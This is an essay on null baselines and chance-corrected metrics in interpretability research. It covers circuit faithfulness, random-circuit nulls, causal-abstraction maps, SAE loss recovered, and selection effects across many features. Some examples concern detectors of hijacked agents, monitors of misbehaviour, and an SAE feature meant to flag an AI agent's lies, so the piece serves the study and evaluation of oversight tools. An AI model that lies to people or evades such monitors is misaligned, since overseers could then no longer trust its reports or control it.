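Faithfulness can exceed 100%, because a circuit can beat the full model by leaving out components that lower the right answer's score. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the fully ablated model has 2.8 and the circuit has 3.1. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.1 − 2.8) / (3.0 − 2.8), or 150%. The ablated model already does nearly as well as the full one, so a change of 0.1 in the circuit's logit difference moves its faithfulness by 50 percentage points. The 150% is mostly a result of how little this ablation affects the behaviour.

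The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so faithfulness above 1 also counts as an error. It averages this distance over circuits of different sizes, and lower scores are better. Arora and colleagues report an average of 0.74 for random circuits of Llama 3.1 and 0.08 for the two best discovery methods. With random circuits as the null, 0.08 becomes a corrected score of 0.89. Random circuits score below 1 partly because the largest ones contain most of the model. One published method scored 0.83 on IOI, which is worse than random.

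### Random circuits of the same size

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets.

The random sets were easy to beat because the researchers drew their edges uniformly from the whole model, without requiring them to connect. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits contain about 2.8% of the edges. To copy a word, a model has to pass information along a chain, such as from the input to one attention head, then to a second head and on to the output. A random 2.8% of edges would include all three edges of a given chain about one time in 46,000. Most random sets therefore probably do little better than the fully ablated model, whose performance the normalised score already takes into account.

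Beating every random set shows that not just any 2.8% of the edges will do, but it doesn't show that the method found the only edges that will. When the researchers repeated the extraction on the same kind of input, pairs of circuits from Pythia-1.4B shared on average only 39% of their combined edges. Two unrelated sets of that size would share about 1.4%, so the method finds something repeatable, but several different circuits can beat every random set.

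Repeated runs are also the right null for claims that two circuits differ. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted with words of different frequency shared 37% of their edges, hardly less than the 39% for repeated runs, so the low overlap is little evidence of separate mechanisms for common and rare words. Across the five models, edges found in only one frequency group's circuits improved accuracy on other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group.

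A random set of edges can also show that a test is too lenient. In source-level evaluation, researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. This is because Pythia-1.4B's graph is so large that a random 2.8% of its edges would include at least one from about 89% of the components. Keeping every outgoing edge of those components would restore about 98% of all the edges, so researchers would be testing almost the whole model.

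### Harder nulls

A fairer random circuit would have as many edges as the real one between the same kinds of component in each pair of layers, but the particular components would be chosen at random. If these random circuits do nearly as well as the real one, the real circuit's success comes from including, say, enough attention heads in the middle layers, and the particular heads matter little. Random circuits should also be able to carry information. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, build theirs from complete paths between the input and the output.

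A published circuit with some of its edges replaced by random ones is an even harder baseline to beat. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, keeping the size the same. The table includes two GPT-2 circuits. For IOI, it shows how often the edited circuits gave the same answer as the full model. For the greater-than task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", it shows how often the edited circuits chose a later year.

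| Edges replaced | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| 20% | 66.2% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| 75% | 47.7% | 53.7% |

With half its edges replaced, the IOI circuit agrees with the model about as often as picking one of the two names at random would. This is better evidence that the published edges matter than the circuit outperforming edge sets that contain almost none of them. But a circuit can beat this null and still be poor. The published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, compared with 11% after 75% of its edges had been replaced.

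Discovery methods search through many candidates, so it is fairer to compare their results with the best of many random circuits than with the average one. Suppose the faithfulness of random circuits follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 1,000 would score about 0.26 on average, so a method that tried 1,000 candidates and reported one with 0.25 would have done no better than chance. Researchers should also score the chosen circuit on new prompts, since part of its advantage may come from the prompts they used to choose it.

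Researchers can also run the same discovery method on an untrained network, as they have done with SAEs. The normalised logit difference won't work here, because an untrained network can't do the task and the full and ablated models both score about 0. Researchers could instead measure how closely a circuit reproduces the untrained network's own outputs. If the method finds equally small and accurate circuits there, finding a small circuit in a trained network is no evidence that training produced it.

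### Formal tests of a circuit

Shi and colleagues turned the idea of a good circuit into hypotheses that data can reject. They tested two circuits that programmers had built into networks and four that researchers had found in trained ones: the IOI and greater-than circuits, the Python documentation circuit and an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. There were three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
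- Independence: after researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its edges.

The built-in circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the documentation circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits, among the best known in the field, failed all three.

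In the first two tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit can pass because there is too little data to show its faults. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes.

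They also compared the four discovered circuits with 100 random ones, and made the comparison harder by increasing the size of the random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

Large circuits have an advantage when they are compared with random circuits that contain 90% of a model's edges. If a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, it will contain all of the 24-edge documentation circuit about 8% of the time, but will almost never contain all of the 235-edge greater-than circuit (both sizes are from Geng and colleagues). Missing a few important edges can be enough to ruin the random circuit's performance. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit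 and about 20% of the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. So a circuit can be more faithful than random ones many times its size even if half its edges are unnecessary.

Shi and colleagues' ablation tests also cast doubt on using the fully ablated model as a floor. With resample ablation, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. If the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0 and the model without its circuit −0.6, completeness is −0.2, below its supposedly ideal value of 0. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, and they conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

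### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the better circuit gets the higher score. Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of equally large circuits found by the same discovery method. They calculated faithfulness on one set of prompts, based on how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's. On a separate, held-out set, they measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer or, in the greater-than task, a valid year. For four tasks in ordinary language models, the table shows how often the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness, then the average loss in held-out performance from choosing it, in percentage points.

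| Discovery method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The null baseline for these error rates is a coin flip, which would choose the worse circuit in half the pairs, or slightly fewer because the researchers don't count ties as errors. Faithfulness is clearly better than a coin flip when measured with resample ablation, but only slightly better when measured with zero ablation.

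Edge-SP with zero ablation has the largest loss, 11.75 points, averaged over only the 42.9% of pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly. Averaged over all pairs, the loss is about 5 points.

The comparison is unfair to zero and mean ablation, because Geng and colleagues always used resample ablation to measure held-out performance. Some of the errors in the last two columns therefore only show again that circuits behave differently under different ablations. The errors in the resample column are harder to dismiss, but most are small. With 100 test prompts, a gap of one or two points could easily be luck. In the experiment with edited versions of published circuits, 333 of the 2,879 errors under resample ablation involved a gap of at least 5 points.

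Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and ablation changes those signals. A circuit can then outscore one that reproduces the model's behaviour better, because the changed signals disrupt it less. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the corrections held on new prompts.

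The 96 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, and some sets restored 80% of the eligible groups of connections. Restoring about 5% of the groups was enough in 60 pairs, which is stronger evidence. A good null would be how often the same search reverses a ranking that was already correct.

Researchers can avoid context distortion by using a circuit to predict what the intact model will do, but they should compare those predictions with the ones people would make without the circuit. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal, and the full model did make mistakes on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability also made these mistakes, so someone who had never seen the circuit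 might have guessed that long lists would be difficult.

### Alignment maps that fit any network

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. In causal abstraction, they look for the algorithm's variables in the network's activations. For IOI, one variable might be the name that appears twice. An alignment map translates the activations into these variables and back. Researchers replace one variable with its value from another prompt and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

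Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. The main assumptions are that a layer's activations still distinguish every input and that, for each output, some setting of those activations produces it. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself and write back activations that produce the required answer.

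The experiments agreed with the proof. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on IOI, although they can't do the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of objects match, random networks scored over 80%. If a trained network also gets 100% on IOI, the test doesn't distinguish it from the random one, and correcting its score against the random one's gives (1 − 1) / (1 − 1), which is undefined.

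Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and they cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small networks trained to repeat sequences do this, but that no large pretrained language model is known to store one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default, provided researchers also report how well linear maps do on a random network.

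Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score on IOI. The complexity of the map needed could therefore help distinguish a trained network from a random one, even when both can reach 100%.

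## When does a score relative to random mislead?

A score relative to random misleads when the way it is expressed hides what matters for the decision, or when the random baseline was too easy to beat. Researchers report the distance from a null baseline in four main ways, which can rank the same results in opposite orders.

### Four ways to report one result

Suppose a tool scores 0.10 on one task, where guessing gets 0.02, and 0.90 on another, where guessing gets 0.50. Each task has 100 cases.

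| Form | Calculation | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | score − null | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Ratio | score / null | 5 | 1.8 |
| Rescaled fraction | (score − null) / (1 − null) | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| z-score | (score − null) / standard deviation of the null | 5.7 | 8.0 |

The tool does much better on the first task when scored by the ratio, but much better on the second when scored by the rescaled fraction, which is the general correction for chance. The results differ because the ratio compares the tool's successes with a guesser's, while the rescaled fraction is the share of a guesser's failures that the tool avoids. On the first task, the tool has five times as many successes as a guesser but avoids only 8 out of 98 failures. On the second, it avoids 40 out of 50.

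Either comparison can be right. Finding five times as many promising drugs as random guessing would is valuable. But a tool that misses 90 out of 100 acts of sabotage is nearly useless, however badly random guessing does.

The difference doesn't reflect where on the scale a rise starts. A rise of 0.08 from 0.02 multiplies successes by five, while the same rise from 0.91 removes eight ninths of the failures. The z-score also depends on the number of cases. If the first task had 1,000 cases, its z-score would be 18 and the order would reverse, although the tool would be no better. A percentile, the share of random results that a score beats, can't separate the tasks because both scores beat more than 99.99% of random results.

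The rescaled fraction exaggerates small differences when the null is close to the maximum. With a null of 0.95, each extra 0.01 in the raw score adds 0.2 to the corrected one, and a similarly small denominator can give a circuit a score of 150%. But the rescaled fraction is still the most useful of the four when a change in the test also raises a random guesser's score. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses it for detectors that get credit for near misses. Widening the window for a near miss raises every detector's score, including a random one's, so the paper subtracts what a random detector would gain.

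### When the baseline is close to zero

Ratios become enormous when the null is tiny. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested SAE features by removing them one at a time and comparing the damage to predictions of the feature's supposed concept with the damage to other predictions. It first divided the damage to the concept's predictions by the damage to the others, and a feature whose removal did almost no damage elsewhere scored 1,644. It then switched to the difference between the two, divided by the standard error of that difference.

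The researchers had trouble with a second ratio, enrichment, which is how common a token is when a feature is active divided by how common it is overall. Suppose a feature is active on 30 of 30,000 tokens, and a rare token appears three times, always when the feature is active. Enrichment is then 3/30 divided by 3/30,000, or 1,000. It would still be 1,000 if the token appeared 29 times, always when the feature is active, although the token would then account for nearly all of the feature's activity. When the researchers first ranked features by enrichment, the top tokens of the highest-ranked features appeared only 3 to 29 times in the test text. They then required at least 60 appearances.

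Ratios are also noisy when the null rate is small. In the final version of the test, 183 of 405 features had the expected effect on their own concept, compared with 2 of 405 control features with similar activity, a ratio of about 90. If one control had passed, the ratio would have been 183, and if four had passed, it would have been 46. The difference would have stayed between 44 and 45 percentage points.

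Running the random baseline only once adds to the problem. A guesser with a 2% success rate has a 13% chance of getting none right in 100 cases, which would make the tool's ratio on the first task infinite. One success would make it 10, and four would make it 2.5. The noise can be large even when the random score isn't small. *Worse than Random* (2026) tested methods for choosing which variables in a dataset to keep, and found that the best and worst random choices could differ by about 0.2 on one quality score. A method could look good or bad depending on which random choice served as the baseline.

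### When the baseline is high

When a metric's maximum is 1, the ratio of a score to the random score can't exceed 1 divided by the random score. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026), random predictions could reach a precision-recall area of 0.90 when most cases were positive. A perfect detector would score only 1.11 times as high as random on such data.

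Scores relative to random are hard to compare when their maximum possible values differ. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* measures how closely the directions in one SAE match those in another after retraining. For a small model trained on arithmetic, the average similarity was 0.73, or 2.44 times random. For one layer of Pythia-410M, it was 4.3 to 4.7 times random, nearly twice the small model's ratio. However, random directions match less closely in a larger space. Their average similarity would be about 0.30 in the small model and roughly 0.10 to 0.12 in Pythia's 1,024 dimensions. The Pythia figure therefore implies a similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.55, which makes its dictionary less reproducible than the small model's despite the larger ratio.

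Drug researchers have a similar problem with the enrichment factor, which divides the share of active molecules among a method's top 1% of choices by their share overall. A perfect method would score 50 if 2% of the molecules were active, but 10 if 10% were. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) re-examined a claim that methods using molecules' three-dimensional shape had an advantage. The advantage disappeared when the paper divided each score by the maximum possible and showed means and medians side by side.

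### When a ratio is the right choice

Abbasi and colleagues tested a hijacked-agent detector that catches 77.1% of attacks and flags 19.2% of harmless runs. Its results show both the uses and the limits of a ratio to chance. The chance level for its precision is the base rate, meaning the share of runs that are attacks.

| Base rate | Precision | Ratio to chance | Rescaled fraction | False alarms per true one |
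|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 3.8 | 0.057 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.0 | 0.003 | 249 |

From a base rate of 2% to one of 0.1%, the ratio rises slightly while the number of false alarms per true one grows twentyfold. The reason is that dividing precision by the base rate gives

precision / base rate = sensitivity / alarm rate

When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the alarm rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate. The ratio therefore levels off at the detector's likelihood ratio of 4.0, however rare attacks become.

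This stability lets a reader multiply a likelihood ratio by the odds of an attack in any setting. The ratio of precision to chance also shows how efficient review is. At a base rate of 2%, a reviewer who reads flagged runs will find 3.8 times as many attacks per run as one who reads runs at random. A ratio is therefore the right choice when someone will multiply it by a known quantity, but a poor choice as a final verdict, because a score four times chance can still be very low if chance is very low.

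A likelihood ratio's null, the false-positive rate, can also be close to zero. If a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour and raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless runs, its measured likelihood ratio is infinite. Its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, so it is safer to report a likelihood ratio of at least 267.

### What a large z-score means

A z-score measures how surprising a result would be under the null, so it grows with sample size even when the advantage over chance is tiny. If a monitor is right on 51% of balanced cases, its accuracy is 2 standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance on 10,000 cases, and 20 above it on a million.

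Changing the null can matter more than adding cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. The paper then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the real BERT was not distinguishable from the copies at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers of the real BERT were distinguishable from those of the copies.

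A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict places' latitude and longitude from their names. Probes on the model's token embeddings, before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation in location, some 100 standard deviations above guessing. To better measure what the layers contribute, the researchers used a null that kept the embeddings and randomised the rest of the network. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above this null, even though the paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight. This gap is good evidence that the layers add some information about location, but the two raw scores are needed to see how much.

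With a limited number of random draws, the usual estimate of a p-value (the probability of a result at least this good under the null) is

p = (1 + number of null results at least as high as the real one) / (number of null results + 1)

If a circuit scores higher than all 20 random circuits, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If it scores higher than all of 100 random circuits, the p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. The p-value is the same whether the circuit beats them narrowly or by a wide margin, so a paper should report the raw scores alongside the percentile.

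### The best of many random features

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for how many would look responsive by chance.

A search through an SAE carries the same risk. Suppose researchers have 100 messages from an AI agent, half of them lies, and want a feature that is active on the lies and silent on the rest. There are 16,384 features, and all of them are useless, so each matches the labels on 50 messages on average. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give a way to calculate how well the best one will do. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k cases right, the probability that all of t independent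 guessers do is

P(best ≤ k) = F(k)^t

If 16,384 guessers each guess at random on 100 cases, the best is expected to get 69.6 right. It gets 72 or more right about 10% of the time and 73 or more about 4% of the time. A search through that many useless features would therefore find one that matches at least 72 of 100 messages about one time in ten, even though 72 is 4.4 standard deviations above the average for a single guesser. With 1,000 messages, the best useless feature would match only about 56%.

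Yauney and Mimno developed this baseline for people who try many prompts and report the best. Trying ten prompts on 100 two-option questions raises the baseline from 50% to 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, the same increase would take more than 10,000 prompts. They tested six language models on 16 tasks, using up to 200 different sets of examples in the prompt. The best prompt beat ordinary guessing in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it did no better than the best of equally many random guessers. Some of the 56 may still be real successes, because different prompts for one model tend to get the same questions right, so they are less likely to produce a high score by luck than the same number of independent guessers.

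A common shortcut overstates the effect of selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) considers a company that submits 50 identical chatbots to a public ranking and keeps the best score. It estimates the gain as

standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

which gives 17.7 points for 50 entries with a standard deviation of 6.34. That formula is accurate only for extremely large N. The exact expected gain for 50 entries is about 14.3 points, which is still a lot for identical chatbots.

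Random features need as many chances to score well as the real ones. According to *When Features Beat Noise* (2025), a useless feature will beat the best of l noise features with probability 1/(l + 1). For 20 noise features this is about 5%, so if researchers tested 16,384 useless features this way, about 780 would pass.

Real features are correlated, so a formula for independent guessers is only a guide. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search avoids the problem, because the features keep their correlations. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) did this for 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B, comparing how far apart demographic groups were in each head's activity with how far apart their answers were in real surveys. Across six pairs of attributes, such as age and political party, the best head's correlation was 0.45 to 0.74. With the groups' labels shuffled, the best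 head still reached 0.34 to 0.46 in the top 5% of shuffles. The real maximum was significantly higher for all six pairs.

The selected scores were significant but still inflated. When Robbani chose heads using some of the prompts or groups and scored them on the others, the correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6 for age and party, and from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 for race and religion.

A further control tested whether heads do well merely because they are small, with 128 numbers each instead of the 4,096 in the model's main stream of activity. Robbani took 1,024 random 128-number projections of that stream and selected the best in the same way. On held-out data, heads scored 0.44 and projections 0.18 for religion and party, but the heads' advantage was small for education and income, at 0.54 to 0.49.

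Researchers who want a list of features rather than a single best one can instead limit the share of false entries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with artificial features called "knockoffs", which copy the correlations among the real features but have no connection to the property under study. Without correction, testing 512 useless features at the 5% level would give about 26 false discoveries.

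Choosing the highest-scoring features can also be unreliable, even when the average score is steady. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scored how interpretable features were on different random samples from the same collection of texts. The top ten features on one sample had no reliable overlap with the top ten on another. Reporting such overlap as a multiple of chance can also mislead. With 258 features, two unrelated top tens share 0.39 features on average, so a single shared feature is already 2.6 times chance.

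### "Loss recovered" and the weak null

All these calculations assume a null worth beating. One of the most common scores for SAEs has a very weak one. To see how much information an SAE keeps, researchers replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the model's loss, its average penalty for poor next-token predictions. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, defines

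loss recovered = (loss with SAE − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after setting the same activations to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and one that reconstructs its inputs perfectly scores 100%.

Zeros are usually a very poor replacement for activations in the middle of a model, because those activations carry nearly everything the earlier layers have computed and the later layers were never trained on an all-zero input. In an invented example, a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.5 with the SAE.

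| Null | Loss of the null | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | 12.0 | 95% |
| Activations set to their average | 7.0 | 90% |
| A much smaller language model | 3.0 | 50% |

Assigning equal probability to all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8, so this zero null is worse than guessing with no knowledge of language. Against the same null, replacing the model with the smaller one would by itself "recover" 90%.

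In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues warn that with a zero null, "even very poorly explaining the behavior can result in high scores". They prefer the comparison with training compute, which is easier to interpret but much harder to calculate because it requires a series of smaller models trained in the same way.

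The zero null does no harm when researchers compare SAEs at the same point in the same model, because any other null would rescale the scores but leave the SAEs in the same order. It misleads when they compare SAEs at different points. Suppose that setting a minor layer to zero raises the loss only from 2.0 to 2.1, and that an SAE there raises it to 2.05. This SAE recovers only 50%, although it raises the loss a tenth as much as the one that recovers 95%.

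Researchers still use the score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it with a zero null, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that results normalised with zeros aren't comparable to those normalised with averages. If a paper reported the three losses, readers could choose their own null.

A badly chosen baseline can also make something look worse than it is. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024) recounts a finding that an SAE's errors damaged a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size, which suggested a problem with SAEs. In two follow-up studies, the effect disappeared when researchers compared the errors with a different kind of change. A random change can match an SAE's error in size but point in a direction that hardly matters to the model.

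### How to build a better null

The following order works for most scores. Suppose the search through 16,384 features found one that matched 80 of the 100 messages, and its discoverers claim it detects lies.

1. **Name the rival explanation.** The feature might have matched by luck. It might respond to a topic that the agent often lies about, such as deadlines. Or it might respond to particular words, which a network with random weights could also distinguish. Each explanation needs its own null.

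2. **Build a null that keeps everything else.** To test for luck, shuffle the labels, which preserves the features' activity and the number of lies. To test for topic, shuffle the labels only among messages on the same topic. To test whether training matters, randomise the network's layers but keep its embeddings. Korznikov and colleagues followed the same principle with their frozen SAEs, which had the same starting values, data order and settings as the fully trained ones.

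3. **Repeat the same selection.** Run the whole search on the null, including any choice of layer or threshold. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) does this for probes on SAE features by selecting and probing the model's raw activations in the same way. An SAE usually has many more features than a layer has raw dimensions, so its best feature still has more chances to be lucky unless the final score comes from new texts.

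4. **Report the raw score, the null's distribution and an interval.** Readers can then calculate whichever of the four forms suits their decision.

It helps to write down what each null preserves and destroys, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* does. None of its 16 null features passed its enrichment test, but the paper concedes that these nulls tested little. Even noisy copies of the best features had an enrichment of only 1.0 to 1.2, compared with 137 to 187 for the originals and a pass mark of 4. A null should also perform as well as it can without the property under test. On the hint test, for example, the fair comparison for a monitor is the blind monitor with the best alarm rate.

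Comparing a score with a null can also show that the score has nothing to do with the claim. The same paper tested maps that translate one language model's activations into another's. A widely used similarity score was 0.61 for both the real maps and randomly rotated ones, because it compares the two sets of activations and does not depend on the map. The researchers also changed one model's activations and used the map to carry the change over to the other model. The effects on the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.80 when they used the real maps and −0.01 when they used the rotated ones. Correcting the similarity score for chance could not have made it a useful test of the maps, since its real and null values were identical.

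For the lie-detecting feature, a report might read:

The best of 16,384 features matched the labels of 80 of the 100 messages used in the search. In 1,000 searches with shuffled labels, the best feature matched 69 on average and never more than 77. On 1,000 new messages, half of them lies, the feature from the original search matched 74% of the labels (95% interval 71% to 77%). When we shuffled the new labels within topics, it matched 61% on average, and between 58% and 64% in 95% of shuffles.

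Accuracy drops from 80% to 74% on new messages, so selection added roughly 6 percentage points. Compared with a coin flip, the feature's corrected score on new messages is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.48. Compared with knowing the topic, it is (0.74 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.33. A developer who can already sort messages by topic easily should use the second figure.
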